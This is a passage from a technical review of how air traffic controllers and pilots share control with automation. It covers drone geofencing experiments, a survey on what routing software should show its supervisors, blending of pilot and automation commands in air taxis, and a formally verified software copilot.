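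These workarounds had side effects because a geofence applied to every drone. A geofence meant for one drone could divert another, sometimes into a new conflict that needed more geofences. Janisch suggests letting controllers assign geofences to individual drones and giving each geofence an expected end time, so that the planner could compare waiting with flying around. For example, a drone should wait if the airspace will reopen in two minutes and the detour takes four.

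Drones came within 600 metres of crewed aircraft nine times in the 72 runs, about once every 40 minutes of simulated traffic. More than half of these losses of separation involved medical helicopters, whose paths were harder to predict, and the display gave no warning of conflicts.

Smaller squares reduced the average distance between drones and crewed aircraft in all four kinds of traffic. This is weak evidence that smaller squares are more dangerous, because the average includes drones far from any crewed aircraft. Controllers also clicked and dragged more with the small squares in two of the four kinds of traffic, but the drones' flights weren't consistently shorter. Most controllers hadn't noticed the change in size, but when asked, they preferred the large squares because these needed less work.

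### Two controllers and 184 drones

The controllers had wanted to direct drones themselves, so the second experiment, part of a European project called AURA, gave them a new display that let them reroute a drone, make it orbit or order it to land. European rules do not provide for such orders, but Janisch and his colleagues wanted to see whether controllers would give them.

Two licensed but inactive tower controllers spent five days at a simulator in Madrid, taking turns in the tower and approach positions. The simulated airport was Valencia, which drones have to cross when flying between the city and an industrial area. Each run lasted 75 minutes and included about 184 drones and 20 to 34 crewed aircraft.

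This time the tower controller also managed the crewed aircraft, speaking by radio to a colleague who acted as their pilots. The controller put flight strips in order as a side task, which drew their eyes away from the screen as looking out of a tower window would. Another participant supervised the high-priority drones, and software handled the routine rerouting.

Janisch identified two strategies. In the active strategy, the controller intervened in the routes of individual drones. In the passive strategy, the controller closed an area and relied on the software to keep every drone out of it.

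The controllers mostly used the active strategy when there were few crewed aircraft. Before closing a corridor that let drones cross near the runway, they would tell an approaching drone to orbit, knowing the corridor would soon reopen. They also stepped in when the software failed to move a drone out of a closed area around a helicopter landing site. They had little choice then, because the helicopter was already on its way.

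When crewed traffic was heavy, both controllers switched to the passive strategy and closed corridors and landing sites in advance. They called this "activate and forget" and felt more comfortable with it because it took the least effort. But one controller said it was easy to forget about the drones when crewed traffic was busy. If a controller closed an area too late, someone had to steer the drones out by hand when there was least time to do it.

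A rough calculation helps explain the switch. Suppose 20 crewed aircraft each cross the paths of three drones. Steering the drones away one by one takes 60 interventions, while closing and reopening an area for each crewed aircraft takes 40. With three times as many drones, steering takes 180 interventions and closing areas still takes 40. However, each closure now diverts or delays nine drones instead of three, and some of the diverted drones may meet other aircraft.

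The controllers did not use most of the available geofences. They kept the area around the runway closed and saw no need to act where crewed aircraft were already flying above the drones, so much of the protection came from the height limit, which requires no action. Both controllers suggested opening more airspace near the airport to drones at quiet times and closing it again on a schedule before traffic built up. This would free the controller to watch for helicopters and other exceptions.

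The controllers also ignored a window that listed drones less than two minutes from entering closed airspace, and they never used the landing command, even in emergencies. They thought the display should offer only the tools they needed, because extra ones tempted them to interfere with the software. Several times they had rerouted drones by hand simply because they reacted faster than the software, which took a few seconds to find a new route.

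With only two participants, the experiment cannot show how common either strategy would be. The controllers in the first experiment had no crewed aircraft to manage, so they might have steered drones because they had nothing else to do. That explanation is now less likely, because the Madrid controllers had plenty to do and still steered drones whenever the crewed traffic allowed it.

### Ten controllers and a red warning

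For the third experiment, Janisch again used Rotterdam and again had participants work through a web browser. Ten licensed controllers from four European countries took part. Six were active tower controllers, two had worked in towers before, and two had no tower rating.

Improvements to the display made the passive strategy easier. Controllers could close a whole area by painting it, or close all the squares along an aircraft's predicted path with one click. They could still order individual drones to wait, fly to the nearest emergency landing site, or land immediately.

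The software now also warned of conflicts. For each grid square, it compared the periods when a drone and a crewed aircraft would be inside. If the periods overlapped, the square turned red, and clicking it showed which aircraft were involved. A circle around each crewed aircraft marked the minimum horizontal distance, which had risen to 1,000 metres.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
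|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Airport | Rotterdam The Hague | Valencia | Rotterdam The Hague |
| Taking part | Through a web browser | In a simulator | Through a web browser |
| Orders to single drones | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warning of conflicts with crewed aircraft | No | No | Yes |
| Control of crewed aircraft | No | Yes | No |

Each controller worked through three scenarios with five crewed aircraft and 20 to 22 drones. Janisch planned eight conflicts and three drone emergencies across the three scenarios. He also added real wind data, with speeds of up to 23 knots. The drones flew at about 24 knots, so one heading straight into the strongest wind would hardly have moved over the ground. Wind could delay a drone, drain its battery or force it to divert, any of which could put it somewhere the controller did not expect.

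Janisch split the controllers into two groups of five. One group had to keep drones at least 1,000 metres horizontally from crewed aircraft, whatever their heights. The other could also separate them vertically, by at least 500 feet. Janisch tested a rule without height because vertical paths are hard to predict, especially for helicopters, and because drones and aircraft near a runway are at similar heights anyway.

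The second group's rule was more permissive. A light aircraft 1,000 feet above the ground is always about 600 feet above the highest drone, so these controllers could leave the drones beneath it alone, while the first group had to clear them away. However, the warning tool did not account for height for either group. It could mark a crossing red even when the second group's rule allowed it, so those controllers had to work out which red squares mattered.

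### Losses of separation that controllers could see coming

Janisch concludes that the display helped controllers detect conflicts, but that they could not always resolve them, which led to several losses of separation. He planned eight conflicts for each controller, so the experiment does not measure how often such losses would happen at a real airport.

The display updated only every five seconds, and an aircraft flying at 100 knots travels more than 250 metres in that time. A drone and an aircraft could therefore come closer together than the display showed.

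Controllers who used the active strategy struggled most, and Janisch judges that the passive strategy was safer overall. This is partly because a controller has to know what both aircraft will do next to steer one around the other. The drones had no right-of-way rules like those crewed aircraft follow, and the software gave each drone the best route for its own mission, which was not always the route the controller had in mind.

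The comparison between strategies is weakened because the controllers chose their own and could switch during a run. A controller who closes an area too late has to steer drones by hand, and a loss of separation that follows will look like a failure of the active strategy even though the mistake came earlier. To separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of acting late, Janisch would have had to assign strategies to controllers or compare interventions that began with the same amount of time left.

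Janisch still sees a use for direct orders as a last resort. A geofence is a clumsy way to move one drone in the last 30 seconds before a conflict, because it may also divert drones that were in no danger, and the controller has to wait to see which way the software will turn the drone.

### Ratings and measured distances

The pilots in NASA's multi-operator simulation rated their awareness highly but also asked for information they lacked. Janisch counted losses of separation, which can be recorded whether or not the controllers noticed them.

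When controllers rate their own awareness, they can only report what they noticed. A controller who misses a drone passing behind a helicopter has no reason to report poor awareness, so the most serious lapses may not appear in questionnaire results.

A controller who feels safe after a loss of separation may disagree with the minimum rather than be overconfident. The 1,000-metre minimum was chosen for research and was not a rule the controllers had worked with, so some might consider a gap of 900 metres between a small drone and a light aircraft acceptable. Comparing each controller's ratings with their own losses of separation, and with how close the aircraft came, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

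In tests of such a display, ratings therefore cannot replace measured distances, but they are still useful for finding out which parts people like or ignore. For example, the Madrid controllers' low opinion of the alert window was a good reason to move the warnings onto the map.

### Conditions that helped and hindered the controllers

The controllers' job in the third experiment was easier than it would be in a tower. They had no radio calls to answer and no runway to watch through a window, so they could give the drones their full attention. The drones also responded instantly, whereas European guidance on dynamic airspace reconfiguration proposes giving drones two minutes to respond, after an advisory period of perhaps ten minutes. In two minutes, a drone flying at 24 knots travels about 1.5 km, farther than the minimum distance the controllers had to maintain.

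Other features made the task harder. Tower controllers can normally ask a pilot to circle, slow down or delay take-off, but here the crewed aircraft followed their planned paths, so the controllers could not use their most familiar way of resolving a conflict. They had years of experience with crewed traffic but had practised this new task only briefly. It is therefore unclear whether controllers in a real tower would do better or worse.

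The software could route drones around a geofence, but when a drone was about to meet a crewed aircraft, it only coloured the square red. Planning methods that resolve such conflicts automatically already exist, but Janisch left them out to see how people would use geofences to resolve the conflicts themselves.

The losses of separation occurred when controllers had to resolve every conflict themselves, so they do not show how often more capable automation would fail. They also do not show that a person would be unnecessary once software can resolve conflicts, because the person would then have to catch its mistakes.

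Suppose, using invented figures, that better software resolved 99 of every 100 conflicts and the controller caught four in five of the rest. Two conflicts in 1,000 would then end in a loss of separation. But a controller who saw one failure a month would have little practice and might not be looking at the screen, as Bainbridge warned. If that controller caught only one in five, the figure would rise to eight in 1,000. The Delft controllers were expecting conflicts and faced several in each session, so their results are weak evidence of how controllers would handle such rare failures.

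Janisch recommends relying less on last-minute action by the controller. Fixed boundaries could protect the standard routes of crewed aircraft, and drones could follow rules for giving way, which would make their movements easier to predict. He also suggests giving the airspace task to a second person so that the tower controller can concentrate on crewed aircraft. The two would have to coordinate, because the tower controller may be the first to learn that a helicopter is departing, while the second person has to clear its path.

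### What a traffic supervisor wants to know

A separate drone traffic supervisor would depend heavily on the routing software and would need some way to judge its decisions. In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) studied what information such a supervisor would want. They distinguish operational transparency, which covers the software's planned actions and their results, from engineering transparency, which covers how it arrived at its answer. Both draw on facts about the environment, which Zou and Borst call domain transparency.

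| Type of transparency | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | What will the drone do, and will it stay clear? | New route, planned turns, predicted closest distance to another aircraft |
| Domain | What limits its options? | Remaining range, permitted mission area, wind, required separation |
| Engineering | How did the software choose the route? | Routes it explored, the cost of each, an animation of the search |

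Zou and Borst drew up twenty such items for software that finds conflict-free routes for drones near an airport, a function missing from the third experiment. In a survey, 24 volunteers from Europe and China then rated how useful each item would be in three imagined situations. Half were licensed controllers and half were drone experts, such as pilots and engineers. In the first situation, a medical drone had to cross near the runway while an aircraft was landing. In the second, the software failed to find a route for that drone. The third involved many drones with different missions.

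Controllers and drone experts both rated operational information as significantly more useful than engineering information. They wanted to know where and when a conflict would occur and whether the new route would solve it. One controller said of the search process, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." More than a quarter of the controllers would never display the algorithm's inner workings, while the drone experts preferred to keep them available.

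The two groups also differed in their interest in seeing the probability of a loss of separation. Some drone experts liked the idea because they could use a high figure to decide when to step in. Controllers were less interested, and one explained that "ATC does not control considering probability". A controller who sees that two aircraft will come too close moves them apart, whether the software estimates the risk at 20 or 80 per cent.

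Neither group found raw wind data very useful. Zou and Borst suggest displaying the areas where the wind is too strong for a particular drone, so the supervisor wouldn't have to work out how a 20-knot wind affects each model.

When the software failed, the volunteers became more interested in how it worked, and some said anything that helped them understand the failure would be useful. Statistical tests only partly supported this change. Controllers rated engineering information as significantly more useful after a failure than in heavy traffic, but not significantly more useful than in the simple case with one drone. For the drone experts, the tests on the written descriptions found no significant differences between situations.

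A later part of the survey showed the volunteers pictures of the proposed displays, but none showed what the software's failed search would look like. The volunteers also had no traffic to manage while answering, so their estimates of the extra workload were guesses.

The survey asked how people would like to intervene, and the answers match the behaviour in Janisch's experiments. More than half of each group ranked direct control of drones first. As traffic became more complex, controllers moved towards geofences, as the two in Madrid had done, while drone experts moved towards steering by hand. Drone experts hired as airport traffic supervisors might therefore favour the strategy that gave Janisch's controllers the most trouble, and their training would have to address that.

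### The case for the plainest display

An earlier European project, ARTIMATION, seems to suggest a simpler answer. According to Zou and Borst, it showed controllers of conventional traffic a computer's solution to a conflict in one of three ways. The plainest, "Black Box", displayed the solution and the instructions for carrying it out. "Heat Map" added the paths the algorithm had explored and how good they were. "Storytelling" previewed the solution step by step and explained the alternatives.

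The controllers preferred the Black Box because they worked under time pressure. They thought explanations would help in initial training, when people are learning what the system can do. In daily work, they wanted the explanations hidden but accessible.

This is partly consistent with the survey. The Black Box showed controllers what the software proposed, which Zou and Borst count as operational transparency. It hid mostly the search and the alternatives, the kind of information that the survey's volunteers also found least useful in normal operation. However, the volunteers wanted to see how close the aircraft would come on the new route, and the Black Box showed only the route.

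A predicted distance is probably worth the space it takes up on the display. If the minimum is 1,000 metres and the display shows a prediction of 700, the controller can reject the route at a glance. But the same software produces both the route and the prediction, so if it uses the wrong wind data, it may propose an unsafe route and calculate a safe distance for it. To catch that error, the controller needs independent information, such as the drone's measured position, to compare with its expected position.

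Both studies recorded what people preferred. Preferring less information is reasonable as long as the software is right, but that preference doesn't show whether controllers with the plain display would notice a bad solution.

The survey's volunteers wanted the most information after a failure, when they would have the least time to read it. Zou and Borst propose that the supervisor first look at what will happen if the drone stays on its old path, then at limits such as a low battery or a strong headwind, and finally at the software's search for a new path. The supervisor can use the first two steps to decide whether the drone should wait or land. The third step may show that the software's grid was too coarse to find a gap between two closed areas, a problem engineers can address after the incident.

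## Pilot and automation sharing control of an air taxi

Delft's controllers closed a block of airspace and then waited to see how the software would reroute the drones. An air taxi pilot works much more closely with the automation, because software turns every stick movement into rotor commands. The software may also calculate its own path. If that path differs from the pilot's, the aircraft can still follow only one course, so the designers have to decide beforehand how it will be chosen.

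### Air taxis in late 2026

Two American developers, Joby and Archer, put a pilot on board. In July 2026 Joby still expected commercial flights by the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*. By November both companies were aiming to start US passenger operations in 2027, according to Ryan's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026). Joby has flown demonstrations in Texas and Florida under a federal trial programme. It cannot begin commercial flights there until it has made substantial progress in tests in which FAA pilots evaluate the aircraft. Those tests will follow more flying by the company in the first half of 2027.

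Archer has permission to fly piloted demonstrations in Los Angeles, but so far only from runways. Its aircraft, Midnight, is designed to take off vertically using its rotors and then cruise on its wing. As of early November, the company had not yet completed the switch from rotors to wing with a pilot on board, but hoped to do so by the end of the year.

The Chinese company EHang makes a pilotless air taxi, the EH216-S, which has Chinese type, production and airworthiness certificates. A joint venture in the city of Hefei holds an operating certificate for pilotless passenger flights. EHang has made more than 5,000 such flights in Hefei, a company executive said in Yan (2026), *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, but it still cannot sell tickets there. Wu (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, reported that regulators had become more cautious after a serious accident in late June and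 that this had delayed final approval. The accident involved a piloted light sport aeroplane with no direct connection to EHang. The company also counts nearly 100,000 flights by its EH216 series, including flights without passengers.

Wisk's pilotless air taxi, like Joby's and Archer's piloted aircraft, still has no FAA type certificate. Wisk's operator would be on the ground, so moment-to-moment sharing of the controls is mainly an issue for the piloted designs.

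### Flying through software

A helicopter pilot's controls change the angle of the rotor blades. An electric air taxi may have eight or more rotors, too many for a person to adjust separately. The pilot instead commands a motion, such as a climb of two metres per second, and software calculates how to produce it. Engineers call this indirect flight control.

The software compares the commanded motion with the measured motion, calculates the forces needed to correct the difference, and divides those forces among the rotors. To bank a simple four-rotor aircraft to the right, it speeds up the two rotors on the left and slows the two on the right. It repeats the calculation many times a second, so it also corrects for gusts without pilot input.

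*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, which a mostly NASA team including Neogi and Graydon presented in May 2025, says that all the electric vertical take-off aircraft now being designed use indirect flight control. In some of the control schemes it describes, pushing the stick sideways commands sideways speed near the hover and bank angle or roll rate in faster flight. This suits the task, since a pilot may want to move a metre to the left above a landing pad but to turn when cruising. But the pilot has to know what a sideways push will command, especially while slowing down to land.

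Earlier studies found that these aircraft could be hard to control as they changed from wing to rotor lift, and researchers proposed an automatic hover mode. It could start automatically below a certain speed, slow the aircraft at a set rate, or stop it over a chosen point. Some versions could make the pilot less aware of what the aircraft is doing and would require frequent checks of the displays.

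Indirect control also limits the problems a pilot can handle. A pilot on board is a backup for navigation errors, blocked landing pads and many equipment faults. But if the software that drives the rotors fails completely, Neogi and colleagues write, it is unclear what the pilot could do, if anything.

### Averaging two commands

With indirect control alone, the pilot still chooses the motion. In shared control, the automation also proposes a motion, and the simplest way to combine the two commands is a weighted average:

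u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_automation

Here u is the command the aircraft follows, and α is the automation's share, from 0 (pilot alone) to 1 (automation alone).

Suppose α is 0.7, the pilot commands a bank of 10° to the right and the automation commands 20° to the left. Counting right as positive, the result is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11, so the aircraft banks 11° to the left, an angle that neither commanded.

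Suppose an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second is 140 metres from a building that extends 5 metres to the right of its flight path and 30 metres to the left. If the aircraft reaches each bank angle instantly, the pilot's command would move it 19 metres to the right by the time it reaches the building, and the automation's would move it 42 metres to the left. Either command alone would clear the building by more than 10 metres. The blended command would move the aircraft 21 metres to the left, into the building. With α at one third, the two commands would cancel out and the aircraft would fly straight into the building.

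In this example, the pilot pushes right but feels the aircraft go left. Pushing harder helps very little. With α at 0.7, the pilot would have to request a 47° right bank just to level the wings, and 80° to get the original 10°.

Blending commands works much better when the pilot and the automation are following the same plan. If the pilot asks for 12° right and the automation for 8° right, the aircraft banks about 9° right and clears the right-hand end of the building by about 12 metres. Averaging can then smooth out a shaky hand or a small sensor error. Blending is dangerous when a bad option lies between two good ones, which is common in low flight among buildings.

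### Handing over control, or limiting it

Designers can avoid averaging the pilot's and the automation's commands by letting only one of them fly at a time, so that α is always 0 or 1. In the example, either one flying alone would clear the building. Switching control between them then becomes the difficulty, and Yamac Sagirli and colleagues list a smooth transition between AI and human control among the unresolved problems.

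Switching control at the wrong time can produce the same bad compromise. Suppose the automation banks 20° to the left for two and a half seconds, and the pilot then takes over and banks 10° to the right. The aircraft is already moving left, and it hits the building about 27 metres to the left of its original path. Whoever takes over needs to know the current plan as well as the position, and may have to finish a manoeuvre they would not have started.

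Another option is for the software to leave the pilot's command alone unless it leads into danger. If the aircraft must stay at least 10 metres from any building, the software leaves a 10° bank to the right unchanged because it clears the wall by 14 metres. If the pilot asks for only 3° to the right, the software increases the bank to about 8° in the same direction, the smallest bank that keeps the required distance.

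This seems the best of the three arrangements for emergencies, but it depends on the software having accurate positions for the aircraft and the building. With a position error of 20 metres, the software could allow a collision or push the aircraft off a safe path. Pilots may also come to rely on a limit they rarely experience.

There is some evidence that such protection helps people learn. *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019) compares participants who first operated a system without help with others who did so after practising with safety assistance. In one environment, nobody who began without help succeeded, while people who had practised with assistance kept some of their skill without it. They had also had more practice by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assistance. It does show that protected practice can give beginners a start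 on a task they would otherwise fail.

### Help that depends on the trainee's skill

Researchers have also tried blending human and automated control for training in an urban air mobility setting. In *Stochastic-Skill-Level-Based Shared Control for Human Training in Urban Air Mobility Scenario*, Byeon, Choi and colleagues had novices fly a simulated multi-rotor aircraft along an S-shaped route between two large buildings. They used a game controller and a first-person view, as a remote pilot might. Six waypoints marked the route, and the aircraft had to reach the landing area at less than 7 metres per second.

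Two experts flew the route first. The software learned their average path and how much they strayed from it at each point, which was little near the waypoints and more in open air. It then judged a novice's error against the experts' own variation, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance. In one dimension, this is:

distance = deviation from the experts' average ÷ the experts' standard deviation

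A novice 2 metres off the average path scores 4 where the experts' standard deviation is half a metre, but only 1 where it is 2 metres. The software therefore allows a wide turn in open air but reacts to the same error beside a waypoint.

During the flight, the software predicted the novice's path two seconds ahead. It gave the novice as much control as possible while keeping the chance of staying within the experts' worst deviation above 50%. The automation's share of control, α in the formula above, could be 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The researchers used three fixed levels because they had found that continuous changes could confuse people about who was in control. The controller vibrated differently at each level.

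Forty novices took part. Ten practised without help, 15 with the adaptive method and 15 with a simpler veto. The veto let the novice's command through if it pointed broadly the same way as the automation's, and otherwise replaced it with zero. In the building example, it would cancel the pilot's right turn and send the aircraft straight into the wall. Everyone first made ten flights by hand, then ten training flights, then five more by hand.

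All three groups became more accurate. The improvement was clearest within the adaptive group, and Byeon and colleagues conclude that their method can speed up training. However, their tests of whether the groups changed differently over the three phases found no significant difference in closeness to the experts' path (p = 0.42), closeness to the waypoints (p = 0.44) or accuracy in the final stage (p = 0.30). The clearer improvement within the adaptive group therefore does not establish that it improved more than the other groups.

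The researchers also fitted a learning curve to each novice's 25 flights:

error = a × (flight number)^(−b)

A larger b means faster learning. With b at 0.2, for instance, the error on the last flight is about half what it was on the first. The groups differed significantly only in the final stage, where the adaptive group learned faster than the group without help. But the curve includes the ten training flights, when the software did part of the adaptive group's flying.

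The study is more convincing on how novices experienced the help. Those with the adaptive method reported a lower workload during training than either of the other groups. Those with the veto moved the controls more, and some said they tried different inputs to stop the vibration, which they took as punishment. They were learning how to stop the vibration as well as how to fly. Designers of pilot training therefore have good reason to avoid that kind of aid.

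The pilot and software had the same marked route to follow in this experiment, so they rarely had reason to choose opposite sides of a building. With α at 0.5, the middle level of help, the commands in the earlier example would still produce a 5° bank to the left and a collision. Blending may suit lessons on a known route but be a poor choice in an emergency when the pilot has seen something the sensors missed. The novices made their final flights only minutes after training, so nobody knows how much of the skill would have lasted.

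### What NASA's researchers say is unknown

Designers often divide a cockpit's work by listing what machines do better and giving them those tasks. Neogi and colleagues argue that this can set the pilot up to fail, because tasks depend on each other. For example, a pilot who no longer navigates may stop comparing the map with the view outside and miss a position error. They write that there is too little research for designers to fully predict the effects of reassigning tasks between pilot and machine, particularly in conditions nobody planned for.

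A related problem arises when one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. If the software decides when to slow down for landing but the pilot is responsible for the result, the pilot has to monitor the software, which is extra work that a list of tasks may leave out. Neogi and colleagues reject the idea that people are simply bad at monitoring. In the 1951 report usually cited for this idea, Paul Fitts and others called people poor *passive* monitors. If the difficulty comes from how the job is designed rather than from a fixed limit of human attention, better tools or more active tasks might help.

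They also want research into what makes communication between pilot and machine clear, timely and accurate. Unlike an airline pilot, a single pilot in an air taxi has no colleague to question a reading or notice a missed step, only the automation. If part of the automation uses machine learning, its decisions may be hard to explain.

The largest gap concerns human resilience, meaning people's ability to cope with hazards that the designers did not foresee. Accident investigators have collected much more information about human error than about how crews keep ordinary flights safe. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of them, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure for the fault. Crews therefore had to improvise a response to broken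 equipment in about one in four of the incidents. If designers removed the pilot's ability to improvise, the aircraft would need another way to handle such faults. The review covered only successful interventions, so it does not measure how often improvisation fails.

To certify an aircraft under the usual standards, engineers have to state how the crew will respond to each failure. After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked the committees behind these standards to deal better with human behaviour, since crews do not always react as designers expect. The industry still has no well-established guide to checking such predictions. Engineers can draw on decades of experience for a conventional airliner, but they need new experiments for an air taxi that divides work between pilot and automation in a new way. Neogi and colleagues add that a pilot may not be a credible safeguard against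 a fault without enough time, awareness and practised skill to respond.

### A software copilot under a pilot's command

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) wrote one such prediction as a formula that a computer could check. They designed a software copilot for an air taxi and tried to prove that the copilot and the pilot together would behave safely.

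The automated copilot's duties come from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. The two principles that mattered most were that a crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and that the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. So if the copilot can detect a bad sensor, it has to tell the pilot and receive an answer, and the interface has to allow both.

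The researchers applied this to two scenarios. In the first, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot detects that the GPS position disagrees with lidar and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's acceleration and rotation. It reports the problem and the corrected position, and the pilot accepts or rejects this assessment.

In the first scenario the software finds the problem, but in the second the pilot is the first to see that a damaged vehicle is blocking the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, which opens a checklist for rerouting. The copilot reminds the pilot about the GPS, calculates routes to other landing sites, presents the best one and explains why. The pilot can accept it or ask for alternatives.

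The copilot consists of if-then rules written in Soar, a system for modelling human reasoning. The researchers ran it in a flight simulator with a model of the AW609, a tiltrotor aircraft, and then worked on the proof.

### Contracts for the software and the pilot

The proof used assume-guarantee contracts. Each part of a system has a contract stating that if its inputs meet certain conditions, its outputs will meet others. A language called AADL describes the parts and their connections. A tool called AGREE then looks for any sequence of events that every contract allows but that breaks a rule for the whole system. If no such sequence can exist, the tool has proved the rule for the model. This method keeps the task manageable because engineers don't have to examine all the code at once.

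Bhattacharyya and colleagues unusually include the pilot as one of the parts. They acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a person as they would on a circuit board, so the pilot's contract records expected behaviour.

They proved nine properties of the team. One is that the pilot answers alerts about unreliable sensors. Four cover which sensor the copilot recommends and which one the aircraft uses, including a rule that the sensor must not change if the pilot disagrees. Another is that the sensor in use is always one of those on board.

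The remaining three proofs show that GPS, lidar or the inertial unit can never be the only reliable sensor. A sensor counts as reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other, so there can never be just one. Suppose GPS gives a height of 100 metres, lidar 140 and the inertial unit 142, and the allowed difference is 5 metres. Lidar and the inertial unit count as reliable, and GPS does not. The same would happen if GPS were correct and the other two were wrong in the same way, and all nine proofs would still hold.

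### If the pilot answers late

One property limits how long the aircraft may use an unreliable sensor. If the aircraft is using GPS when GPS is unreliable, at least one of three things must be true: the pilot disagreed with the alert, GPS became unreliable in the current step, or no sensor was reliable in the previous step.

The proof needs two contracts. Under the copilot's contract, the aircraft keeps its current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another is available. Under the pilot's contract, the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" one step after an alert. The table shows a case in which GPS fails in step 1 and lidar is still reliable and recommended.

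| | Pilot agrees in step 2 | Pilot disagrees in step 2 | Pilot has not answered by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use, step 1 | GPS | GPS | GPS |
| Sensor in use, step 2 | Lidar | GPS | GPS |
| Why the aircraft uses it | The pilot accepted the change | The pilot chose to keep it | Nobody has decided |
| Does the property hold in step 2? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last column, the copilot follows its contract by waiting, but the property still fails. The pilot has not disagreed, GPS did not fail in this step, and lidar was available. If the answer comes in step 6, the property is false from step 2 through step 5. The contracts do not specify how long a step lasts. At one second per step, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second would cover 120 metres with a faulty position during those four steps.

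AGREE correctly proved that the team is safe in this respect if the pilot always answers on time, as the pilot's contract specifies. Read literally, the contract even requires a new answer in every step while GPS stays unreliable, although an interface could repeat the last answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late or missing answers to future work, and gave high workload as a likely reason for a pilot not answering.

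An interface can enforce some of the expected behaviour, for example by greying out the command to abort a landing when the aircraft is not landing, but it cannot make a busy pilot answer a question.

A time limit would remove the assumption. If the copilot switched to lidar after five steps without an answer, engineers could try to prove that a bad sensor never stays in use for longer than that unless the pilot chose it or there was no alternative. That proof would hold even if the pilot were asleep. However, the software would sometimes act without the pilot's agreement, contrary to the principle the researchers began with, and a false alarm could cause it to replace a good sensor while the pilot was busy landing. This trade-off seems reasonable for a sensor change that the pilot can reverse, but it would be harder to defend for the choice of a landing site.

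The property also holds when the pilot is wrong. If the pilot rejects a correct alert, the faulty GPS stays in use, as the contracts require. The proof shows that the pilot keeps authority, but whether that makes the flight safer depends on how often pilots judge such alerts correctly.

### Mistakes that the proofs uncovered

The contracts describe what the copilot should do, so the researchers also had to check the program itself. They translated its rules into the language of nuXmv, another checking tool, and ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing.

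This work and the simulations uncovered nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation and one in its requirements. In one case, the rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle could exceed its maximum. A person testing the copilot in a simulator could easily miss such a gap.

The ninth error was in the pilot's contract. The modelled pilot chose a landing site one step after the options were ready, which was too late. Changing a formula fixes this in the model, but a real pilot needs time to read the options.

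Two findings call for some caution about the method. An incorrectly declared variable once made every property pass, including those that should have failed. The researchers noticed the error, but others looking only for passes might have missed it. The program also did not fully match its contract, because it recommended the new sensor without first checking that the sensor was reliable. The proof about the team and the checks on the program therefore concern two slightly different copilots. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend building the program from the contracts in future and keeping the two consistent.

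### Later work on the assumptions

The project continued until 2023. Neogi and colleagues report that the team later analysed how component faults affect the pilot and copilot, but they give no result for a pilot who fails to answer.

The team also let the copilot learn how large a sensor error had to be before a particular pilot wanted an alert. In training, the learned preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials, and the researchers proved each requirement again with learning included. False alarms fell when the copilot could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of flight, which should make real pilots more willing to answer. However, a script supplied the pilot's responses during training, and other starting values could have led to different thresholds. A pilot who dislikes interruptions might also teach the copilot to withhold alerts. The contract requires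 the pilot to answer only when there is an alert, so the pilot would still meet it while the aircraft used a bad sensor.

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University examined the assumption that somebody is checking the vehicles by simulating a day of drone deliveries with five vehicles and 60 flights, in which one vehicle had a weakening battery. None of the ways of sharing the monitoring detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked, and as the workload rose, checks came too late to be useful. The agents were computer models, so the results don't measure how often real people would miss the fault. They do show that a pilot could fail to answer in the next step without anyone being careless, because an agent with too many tasks has to postpone some of them.

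A proof covers only the situations in the model, so it offers no protection against a dangerous one that engineers left out. A group at Iowa State University developed a method that looks for such omissions before the proving starts. In the sensor case, it should prompt engineers to ask what happens if the pilot stays silent.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended a hazard analysis to cover combinations of actions by several controllers. They look for gaps, in which nobody acts, and overlaps, in which two controllers act at once. A pilot who does not respond to an alert leaves a gap. A time limit on the response would close it, but could create an overlap if the pilot rejected the alert just as the copilot switched sensors. The researchers also reviewed 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service tended to have more complex forms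 of collaboration. They did not choose the examples to be representative, but the pattern suggests that designers are adding complex forms of collaboration faster than analysts are learning to check them.

Neogi and colleagues expect some hazards to escape every analysis. They recommend introducing new ways of dividing control between pilot and automation first in work such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the benefit can justify an unknown risk. They also recommend collecting data that could reveal problems before an accident. Meanwhile, Archer is preparing to fly at the 2028 Olympic Games in Los Angeles.

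## American and European rules on who is in control

The proof about the software copilot held only if the pilot always answered on time. The FAA has proposed removing the pilot for drones flying beyond visual line of sight. Its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) would add Part 108 to the American aviation regulations and divide the pilot's duties among the company, two kinds of staff and the software. European rules keep a remote pilot and require the company to provide evidence that this person can do the job. Neither set of rules specifies how many drones one person can safely supervise.

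Part 108 is not yet law. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and missed Congress's 16-month deadline for a final rule, which fell on 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported the next morning in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the text was still with the White House office that reviews federal rules, where it had been since 10 July. The final version may differ from the proposal.

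### Waivers and exemptions today

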